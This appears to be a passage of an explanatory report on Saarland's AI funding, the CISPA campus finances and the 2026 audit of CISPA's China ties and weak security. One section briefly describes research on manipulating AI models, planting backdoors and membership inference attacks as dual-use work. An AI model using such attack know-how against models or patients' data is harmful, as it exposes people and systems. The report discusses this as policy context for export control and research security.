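The CDU proposed a narrower focus in September 2025. In *Vertrauenswürdige KI (Trustworthy AI) als Standortprofil des Saarlandes* (2025), the CDU parliamentary group called for Saarland to become a model region for trustworthy AI, by which it meant AI that is secure, transparent and compliant with data protection rules. The federal coalition agreement promises to promote such AI, and the CDU argued that Saarland was the right place to do it because it has both the research institutes and industries that need secure systems. It asked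 the government to:

- develop a model project called "Trustworthy AI – Made in Saarland" with the federal government and the EU;
- set up a European coordination centre for trustworthy AI with CISPA;
- attract start-ups and larger companies with funding programmes;
- create a test region with the car and defence industries for uses such as autonomous driving and cyber defence;
- include trustworthy AI in university courses, vocational training and further education.

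The motion included no cost estimates. It is unclear whether parliament adopted it, but the CDU could not have passed it without the SPD, which governs alone with an absolute majority. Two months later, none of the five proposals appeared among the fund's projects, and the CDU had signed the joint motion, which defends the broad approach.

### SaarNex and the regular grants

The largest recent project with AI in its title is SaarNex, which the state presented on 2 July 2026. It has about €29.5 million until 2032, according to Saarland University's *SaarNex* (2026). The Transformation Fund supports the project, but the announcement does not give the fund's share. Saarland's university of applied sciences, htw saar, coordinates the project. The partners are Saarland University and the Fraunhofer Institute for Non-Destructive Testing, which develops ways to examine materials without damaging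 them.

SaarNex combines AI with sensors and neurotechnology, mainly for health care and critical infrastructure. Its aims include reducing the energy AI needs by copying how the brain focuses on important signals and suppresses the rest, and building systems that monitor infrastructure or assist patients. Seventeen research groups share the funding, an average of about €270,000 a year each, which is enough for roughly three researchers.

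Jakob von Weizsäcker, the finance and science minister, wants such research to lead more quickly to products, business models and well-paid jobs. Several companies have said they intend to start or expand their own research, but the announcement does not give their names or the amounts they will invest. Neither CISPA nor DFKI is among the partners, so the project adds a new group to Saarland's AI research and does little to expand the existing centres.

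The state makes modest regular payments to those centres, including €5.6 million to CISPA in 2025. Its contribution to DFKI, which depends on project funding, is harder to determine. DFKI is one of several participants in EnFoSaar, an energy research project for which the Transformation Fund has approved €23 million.

### The campus in St. Ingbert

Saarland alone is paying for the campus, whose maximum price is more than 60 times the state's regular payment to CISPA in 2025.

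The state government announced the project at the end of 2023. In September 2025 Saarland committed, as a shareholder, to pay CISPA up to €350 million to buy and equip the campus. In early October CISPA signed a contract to buy the land from a developer, who must also construct the buildings for a fixed price. Work began that month, and the building permit followed in December. The campus should open in 2029 and bring together all of CISPA's staff in Saarland.

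CISPA's prepayments and construction in progress rose from €4.9 million to €27.8 million during 2025, almost entirely because of this project. CISPA invested €4.8 million in the campus in 2024 and €22.3 million in 2025. Much of this was still unpaid at the end of 2025. The state had contributed only €12 million by then, and CISPA's unpaid bills to suppliers had grown from €0.7 million to €16.2 million. Contracts for another €259.3 million fall due between 2026 and 2029. That leaves about €64 million of the maximum for equipment and anything else that CISPA has yet to order.

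The fixed price protects CISPA against rising building costs, and its management considers the financing secure. But the state has promised money until 2029, while parliament can approve emergency loans for only one year at a time. If parliament stopped renewing the emergency declaration, or a court rejected it, Saarland would have to pay the rest from its ordinary budget.

How full the buildings get depends on how much CISPA grows. It is about 300 people short of its target of 1,000 employees, and even at that target the campus would cost up to €350,000 per employee. CISPA expects its core funding to level off in 2026 and the number of staff on core funding to stabilise unless there is another phase of growth. It expects to pay for such a phase with an extra €40 million, which its funders have approved for the period up to 2030.

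### Economic results

The clearest benefit so far is the jobs at the institutes, and federal money pays for many of those jobs. There is much less evidence of an effect on the rest of the economy.

In 2025 five new start-up projects joined CISPA's incubator, which received about €4 million from the federal research ministry. Two earlier projects became the companies Inputlab and Detesia. Kertos, whose software helps companies comply with regulations, raised €14 million from private investors, the most any CISPA start-up has received. But Kertos is based in Munich, so much of the benefit probably goes there. CISPA's accounts do not show how many people its spin-offs employ or how many of the companies have stayed in Saarland.

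The fund's best-known success in attracting a company is Vetter, which is moving onto part of the Ford site. Vetter makes drugs for other companies, so its arrival is weak evidence of the AI institutes' appeal. The ifo Institute found that Saarland companies asked for digital skills in about 45 percent of the job advertisements they placed between 2019 and mid-2025, but this is also weak evidence because digital skills include much more than AI.

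Saarland rose six places to sixth among the 16 states in the *Länderindex 2026* (2026) by Bitkom, the digital industry's association. The index measures how digital each state is in four areas, and the overall score is the average of the four.

| Area | Saarland's score | Average of all states | Rank | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital economy | 58.3 | 49.2 | 6 | +2 |
| Digital infrastructure | 62.2 | 65.6 | 10 | +5 |
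| Government and administration | 53.1 | 54.7 | 10 | +6 |
| Digital society | 73.2 | 64.8 | 1 | +1 |
| Overall | 61.7 | not given | 6 | +6 |

Much of this has little to do with AI research. The "digital society" category, in which Saarland came first, covers school lessons and people's digital skills. All types of school in Saarland have at least six compulsory hours of computer science, and 5 percent of teachers teach the subject, compared with an average of 3 percent. Residents' digital skills ranked only tenth. In administration, the state had put 40 percent of the relevant public services online, 11 percentage points more than in 2024 but only about average.

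The "digital economy" category is closer to what the government wants from AI. Computer science attracts 11.7 percent of new students in Saarland, compared with 9.7 percent nationally. Yet the state had only 2.2 new start-ups per 100,000 inhabitants, against an average of 4.1. That is about 22 new companies, where the average rate would have produced about 41. The Transformation Fund has approved €57.5 million to increase the number of start-ups, most of it for two investment funds and the rest for an incubator and a financing programme for founders.

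## What went wrong at CISPA in 2026, and what has followed?

In September 2026 auditors reported that CISPA had failed to protect sensitive knowledge and had worked with risky partners in China. They could not tell whether any of that knowledge had leaked. Michael Backes, the founding director, left within days, and the federal government and Saarland, which own the centre, are reorganising it.

### Early warnings and an offer of money

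The federal research ministry apparently knew of security concerns about CISPA for years. Its reply to a question in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, suggests that security agencies told it in 2023 of continuing concerns, according to Asar, Lübcke and colleagues (2026) in *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland*. The ministry then reportedly asked CISPA for a research security strategy, a plan to keep sensitive knowledge from reaching foreign states or militaries without authorisation. Asar, Lübcke and their colleagues, who are members of parliament for the Greens, an opposition party, put 25 questions about the case to the government in August.

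CISPA first presented such a strategy to its supervisory board on 10 June 2026, more than two years after the warning. The ministry wanted the strategy to take effect at once, but CISPA still had to draw up a timetable with milestones for the board's next meeting.

Eight days before CISPA presented the strategy, it was publicly offered the prospect of about €45 million more a year, permanently. This would raise its core funding by about 80 percent from its 2025 level. If the usual nine-to-one split applied, Saarland would pay €4.5 million of the increase. It is unclear how the sum relates to the extra €40 million that CISPA's funders had already approved for the years to 2030.

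The offer fitted CISPA's scientific record. When an international panel gave the centre its top mark in June 2025, CISPA (2025) expected the result to have a major effect on its funding. But the panel was judging research, and a centre can do excellent research even if its network is badly protected. According to press reports cited by the Greens, the security agencies still held that CISPA had not dispelled their fundamental concerns. The Greens asked whether the ministry knew this on 2 June, when the offer became public.

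### The allegations

On 18 June the business newspaper Handelsblatt published an investigation into CISPA's ties with China. It alleged that CISPA had worked with Chinese scientists linked to military circles and with universities that may be on US sanctions lists, according to osna.fm's *German Research Ministry Demands Investigation into Cispa's Alleged Ties to China*. A US listing does not in itself make cooperation illegal in Germany, but it is a good reason to look closely at a partner. Handelsblatt also wrote that sensitive data and know-how about AI and cybersecurity could have reached China, according to Löw (2026), *Prüfbericht wirft IT-Forschungszentrum Cispa Mängel vor*. The later audit neither confirmed nor refuted this suspicion.

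The newspaper also counted the members of two research groups and found that 18 of 19 in one, and all in the other, were of Chinese origin. It pointed to a 2017 Chinese law that obliges citizens to help the intelligence services when asked. None of this is evidence that anyone passed on knowledge. The law covers every Chinese citizen, so it does not show what a particular researcher has done, and a person's origin does not establish citizenship. In a separate case in May 2026, the authorities in Munich arrested two people on suspicion of seeking militarily useful research for a Chinese intelligence service. Both were German citizens, according to the Greens' introduction to the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzungsstand der Nationalen Plattform für Forschungssicherheit und Sicherheitsanforderungen im deutschen Wissenschaftssystem* (2026).

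Researchers' commitments and access matter more. The Greens asked whether Chinese state programmes had funded CISPA or its research groups since 2019, and whether the funders had gained reporting rights or rights to the results. They also asked how many CISPA researchers held grants from the China Scholarship Council, whose statutes, they say, require loyalty to the state. A grant with such a condition can create a conflict of interest that an employer should know about and manage. The Greens did not claim to know the answers to their questions.

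The ministry promised a rapid review as soon as the report appeared. On 22 June CISPA's shareholders commissioned an outside audit and released Backes from his operational duties until it was complete. They wanted to rule out any appearance of a conflict of interest, according to CISPA's *Shareholders decide on independent review of the allegations raised in the press* (2026). Backes remained scientific director in name and supported the audit. Cooperation with China paused the same day. The audit went to a forensic team from the accounting firm KPMG, and the team included a former investigator of the fraud at the payments company Wirecard. The team was at work by early July, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Sind sicherheitsrelevante Daten am CISPA nach China abgeflossen?* (2026).

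Both governing and opposition politicians took the allegations seriously. Marc Henrichmann, a Christian Democrat who chairs the Bundestag panel that oversees the intelligence services, said the domestic intelligence service had explicitly warned of China's interest in CISPA, according to osna.fm's *German Politicians Worry Over CISPA's China Ties Amid Security Concerns*. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens argued someone should have examined the partnerships as soon as it became clear how closely Chinese research institutions work with the military.

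### Attacks on AI as dual-use research

CISPA's subject makes such an examination difficult because the same research can help both defenders and attackers. The publications that worried the Greens deal with manipulating AI models, with backdoors (hidden functions that a particular input can trigger) and with flaws in firmware, the software built into devices. Security researchers study attacks because developers cannot defend a system against an attack they do not know about. *ML-Leaks* describes a membership inference attack that a hospital can use to test whether its own model exposes patients, but an outsider could follow the same instructions to expose them.

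Machines are easier to classify than attacks on AI models, because an export list can require a licence for any machine tool more precise than a set limit. No comparable number separates a harmless attack from a dangerous one.

Publishing an attack on a model can also help attackers for longer than publishing a firmware flaw. A manufacturer can repair a firmware flaw before researchers describe it, so the description is of little use against updated devices. A weakness in the way models learn may have no complete repair. Membership inference, for instance, still worked on some models nine years after its first publication. But keeping such an attack secret would leave developers unaware of the weakness.

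The Greens' question names the main laws: Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act, the ordinance that accompanies it, and the EU's Dual-Use Regulation. They work roughly as follows:

- Anyone who wants to export an item on the EU's control list to a country outside the EU needs a licence first.
- The list covers software and technical knowledge as well as goods. Emailing a file to someone abroad, or giving them access to it online, can count as an export.
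- An item that is not on the list also needs a licence if the authorities inform the exporter that it may serve certain weapons programmes or military purposes. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must report it.
- The list's controls on knowledge do not apply to basic scientific research or to information that is already public.

The last rule exempts much of what universities do, but its limits are hard to apply to CISPA's work. A draft that a researcher sends to a co-author in China is not yet public, even if a conference publishes the same text three months later. An attack on a commercial AI product may also be too close to practical use to count as basic research. So a research centre has to check whether the exemption applies before it shares drafts or code.

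The science management magazine duz (2026) describes export control and research security as closely related but distinct systems. Export control determines whether a transfer is legal, while research security also covers legal cooperation that may be unwise, for example with a university that works closely with the military. The China Defence Universities Tracker, a database from an Australian think tank, is one tool for finding such universities. It covers institutions and does not consider researchers' nationality.

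The Greens asked whether CISPA had documented export control checks for sensitive joint publications. The AfD, the largest opposition party, asked in *Forschungssicherheit in der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026) how many such checks CISPA had carried out since its foundation. That number would show whether the centre had a working procedure or left the decision to individual researchers.

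A leak would involve something CISPA meant to keep secret, such as unpublished code, details of a flaw the manufacturer has not yet fixed, or a partner company's trade secrets. Reading a paper that CISPA has published is not a leak, because anyone can do so, including the Chinese army.

### The audit's findings

KPMG's 400-page final report was ready on 22 September. The next day Dorothee Bär, the federal research minister, briefed the Bundestag's research committee. The full report is confidential, so the public has only summaries, such as Löw's and the Bundestag's *Bär stellt erste Ergebnisse der CISPA-Sonderprüfung vor* (2026).

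| Question | Allegation | Auditors' finding | Publicly proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did CISPA work with risky Chinese partners? | Yes, including scientists linked to the military | Yes, it cooperated and published with risky people and institutions | The auditors' evidence is confidential |
| Did CISPA protect its data and trade secrets properly? | Its safeguards may have been inadequate | No, and sensitive findings could have leaked at any time | The auditors' evidence is confidential |
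| Did sensitive findings reach China? | They may have | The auditors could neither confirm it nor rule it out | No |

The auditors considered CISPA's organisation and technical safeguards wholly inadequate to protect trade secrets from unauthorised disclosure abroad, according to the science journalist Jan-Martin Wiarda, quoted in *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026). The auditors also found failings in CISPA's management. This is an embarrassing result for a national centre for information security, whether or not anyone exploited the weaknesses.

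To find out whether someone has taken data, investigators usually need records of who logged in, which files they opened and where they sent them. The auditors could not draw reliable conclusions from the data available at CISPA. Their failure to find a leak is therefore weak evidence that there was none, because a leak might have left no trace. Bär told the committee that the centre's doors had stood wide open, but an open network does not show that anyone used it to steal something.

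KPMG's audit could identify poor safeguards and risky partnerships, but only a court can decide whether anyone broke the law. The audit cost the federal government about €1.7 million, according to *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung* (2026), a November news report on an answer from the government. That equals about 3 percent of CISPA's core funding for 2025.

### The ministry's oversight and secrecy

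In its defence, the ministry asked for a strategy after the warning and acted within days of the press report. But it also helped to supervise CISPA in the years between. Asked about its oversight, the ministry pointed to the supervisory board, the scientific advisory board, yearly checks on how CISPA spent its grants, and the preventive work of the interior ministry, the domestic intelligence service and the federal police. Most of these have other purposes. Scientific advisers judge research, and a spending check shows where money went. The supervisory board was better placed to press for a strategy, and the shareholders could have given CISPA's managers direct instructions.

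Bär announced that her ministry would represent itself on the supervisory board again, which implies that someone else had been representing it. Karl-Eugen Huthmacher, a former state secretary at the ministry (CISPA, 2025), has chaired the board since it elected him in November 2025 and was already a member before that. Saarland shares the responsibility, since its minister-president was deputy chair in 2025.

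The Greens wanted to know whether KPMG's task included possible failures in the ministry's supervision. If it did not, the audit could explain how CISPA came to have weak safeguards, but not fully why nobody made it improve them sooner.

Secrecy makes the ministry's role harder to judge. In June the government classified its entire answer to 22 earlier questions from the Greens about research security in Germany. Some of these concerned only the budget and number of posts for a new advisory service. Only authorised readers could see the answer, in the Bundestag. In September the government declined to give details of a possible leak at CISPA while the audit was running, as the Bundestag's *Kein neuer Stand zum möglichen Wissensabfluss im Fall CISPA* (2026) reported. A week later Bär said that, after a legal review, the full audit report had to be classified as confidential.

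There are good reasons to withhold parts of such a report. Describing network security holes that CISPA has not yet closed could help attackers, and naming researchers could ruin their careers over unproved suspicions. These reasons apply less to an account of what the ministry knew and when. While that account remains secret, the public has to rely on a summary from a minister whose own department is under criticism.

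### CISPA after Backes

Rhein-Zeitung's *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026) reported Backes's departure as director on 24 September. He and the centre parted by mutual agreement following the audit, according to CISPA's *Governance and Organization*. Agreeing to leave is not an admission of wrongdoing. The CISPA page lists only Kevin Streit under leadership and mentions no successor to Backes. Streit runs the administration and was already part of the management alongside Backes.

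CISPA had begun to change before the audit ended. Its organisation chart of 15 July (CISPA, 2026) includes a unit for research security and export control that reports to the management. The unit seems to be new, because the April 2026 chart shows units for data protection and internal auditing in the same place but none for research security. Mario Daniels headed the unit and was also responsible for public affairs, so research security did not have a full-time head at that stage.

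The federal government and Saarland are now restructuring the centre. Markus Weißkopf of Research.Table, a specialist news service, expects power to move from the management to the shareholders, and so to politicians. The shareholders could already instruct the managers, so new rights alone would not solve the problem. The shareholders would also need people who understand the research well enough to notice a risk and who act on warnings from the security agencies.

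It is unclear whether CISPA will get the extra €45 million a year, or which of the paused projects with China will resume. The money matters particularly to Saarland, which is paying for a campus in St. Ingbert designed for a larger CISPA.

### How open should research be?

Backes replied to his critics on LinkedIn that exchanging information is the main purpose of a scientific partnership that both sides have deliberately entered into, and is neither a fault nor a breach. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a joint publication as a leak. It does not answer the auditors' criticism of the network, because weak access controls expose material that nobody has decided to share. It also leaves open whether CISPA should have entered into some of the partnerships.

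Alicia Hennig, a China specialist, believes that academia underrates the danger. She is a fellow at the Stockholm Center for Research and Innovation Security, according to ISDP's *Alicia Hennig was interviewed by Deutschlandfunk and regional German broadcasters* (2026). She argues that researchers still think in terms of open science and are slow to deal with geopolitical risks. This is an expert's impression, but it is consistent with CISPA's long delay in producing a strategy and with the Greens' references to a second Handelsblatt investigation, in July, into other leading German researchers with sensitive contacts in China.

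Many people in politics and science now want stricter rules. *Politiker fordern Sicherheitscheks für Forschungseinrichtungen* (2026) reports that politicians from the SPD, the CDU and the Greens called for a nationwide review of research security. In June, Melanie Maas-Brunner, a former BASF executive who heads an association that supports German research, had asked for clear guidelines on working with China, according to osna.fm's *German Science Leaders Demand Stricter Due Diligence for Chinese Research Partnerships*. The EU had already restricted the participation of institutions based in China in several parts of its research programme Horizon Europe in December 2025, according to the Bundesregierung's *Forschungssicherheit und wissenschaftliche Kooperationen mit China* (2026).

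A ten-point plan for research security, which was circulating by early October, is more contentious. Wiarda called it an attack on the autonomy of research institutions and a challenge to the traditional relationship between science and the state. Outsiders cannot check his description because the plan is unpublished, and its content may still change. But his underlying concern is reasonable, because officials who decide which partnerships are safe can also end up deciding which research is possible, and the German constitution protects academic freedom.

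Wiarda also argued that the plan contradicts the May 2025 recommendations of the Wissenschaftsrat, the council that advises Germany's governments on science. The council wants to protect research while preserving academic freedom and avoiding excessive bureaucracy. It also expects researchers to contribute to the security of a democratic society.

The new advisory service, the National Platform for Research Security, is closer to this approach. The federal government, the states and the main science organisations agreed on its outline in December 2025. It is meant to coordinate, inform and advise research institutions, which would still assess the risks of their own partnerships. Under the original timetable, its service office would open in limited form in autumn 2026 and the platform would be fully operational from January 2027.
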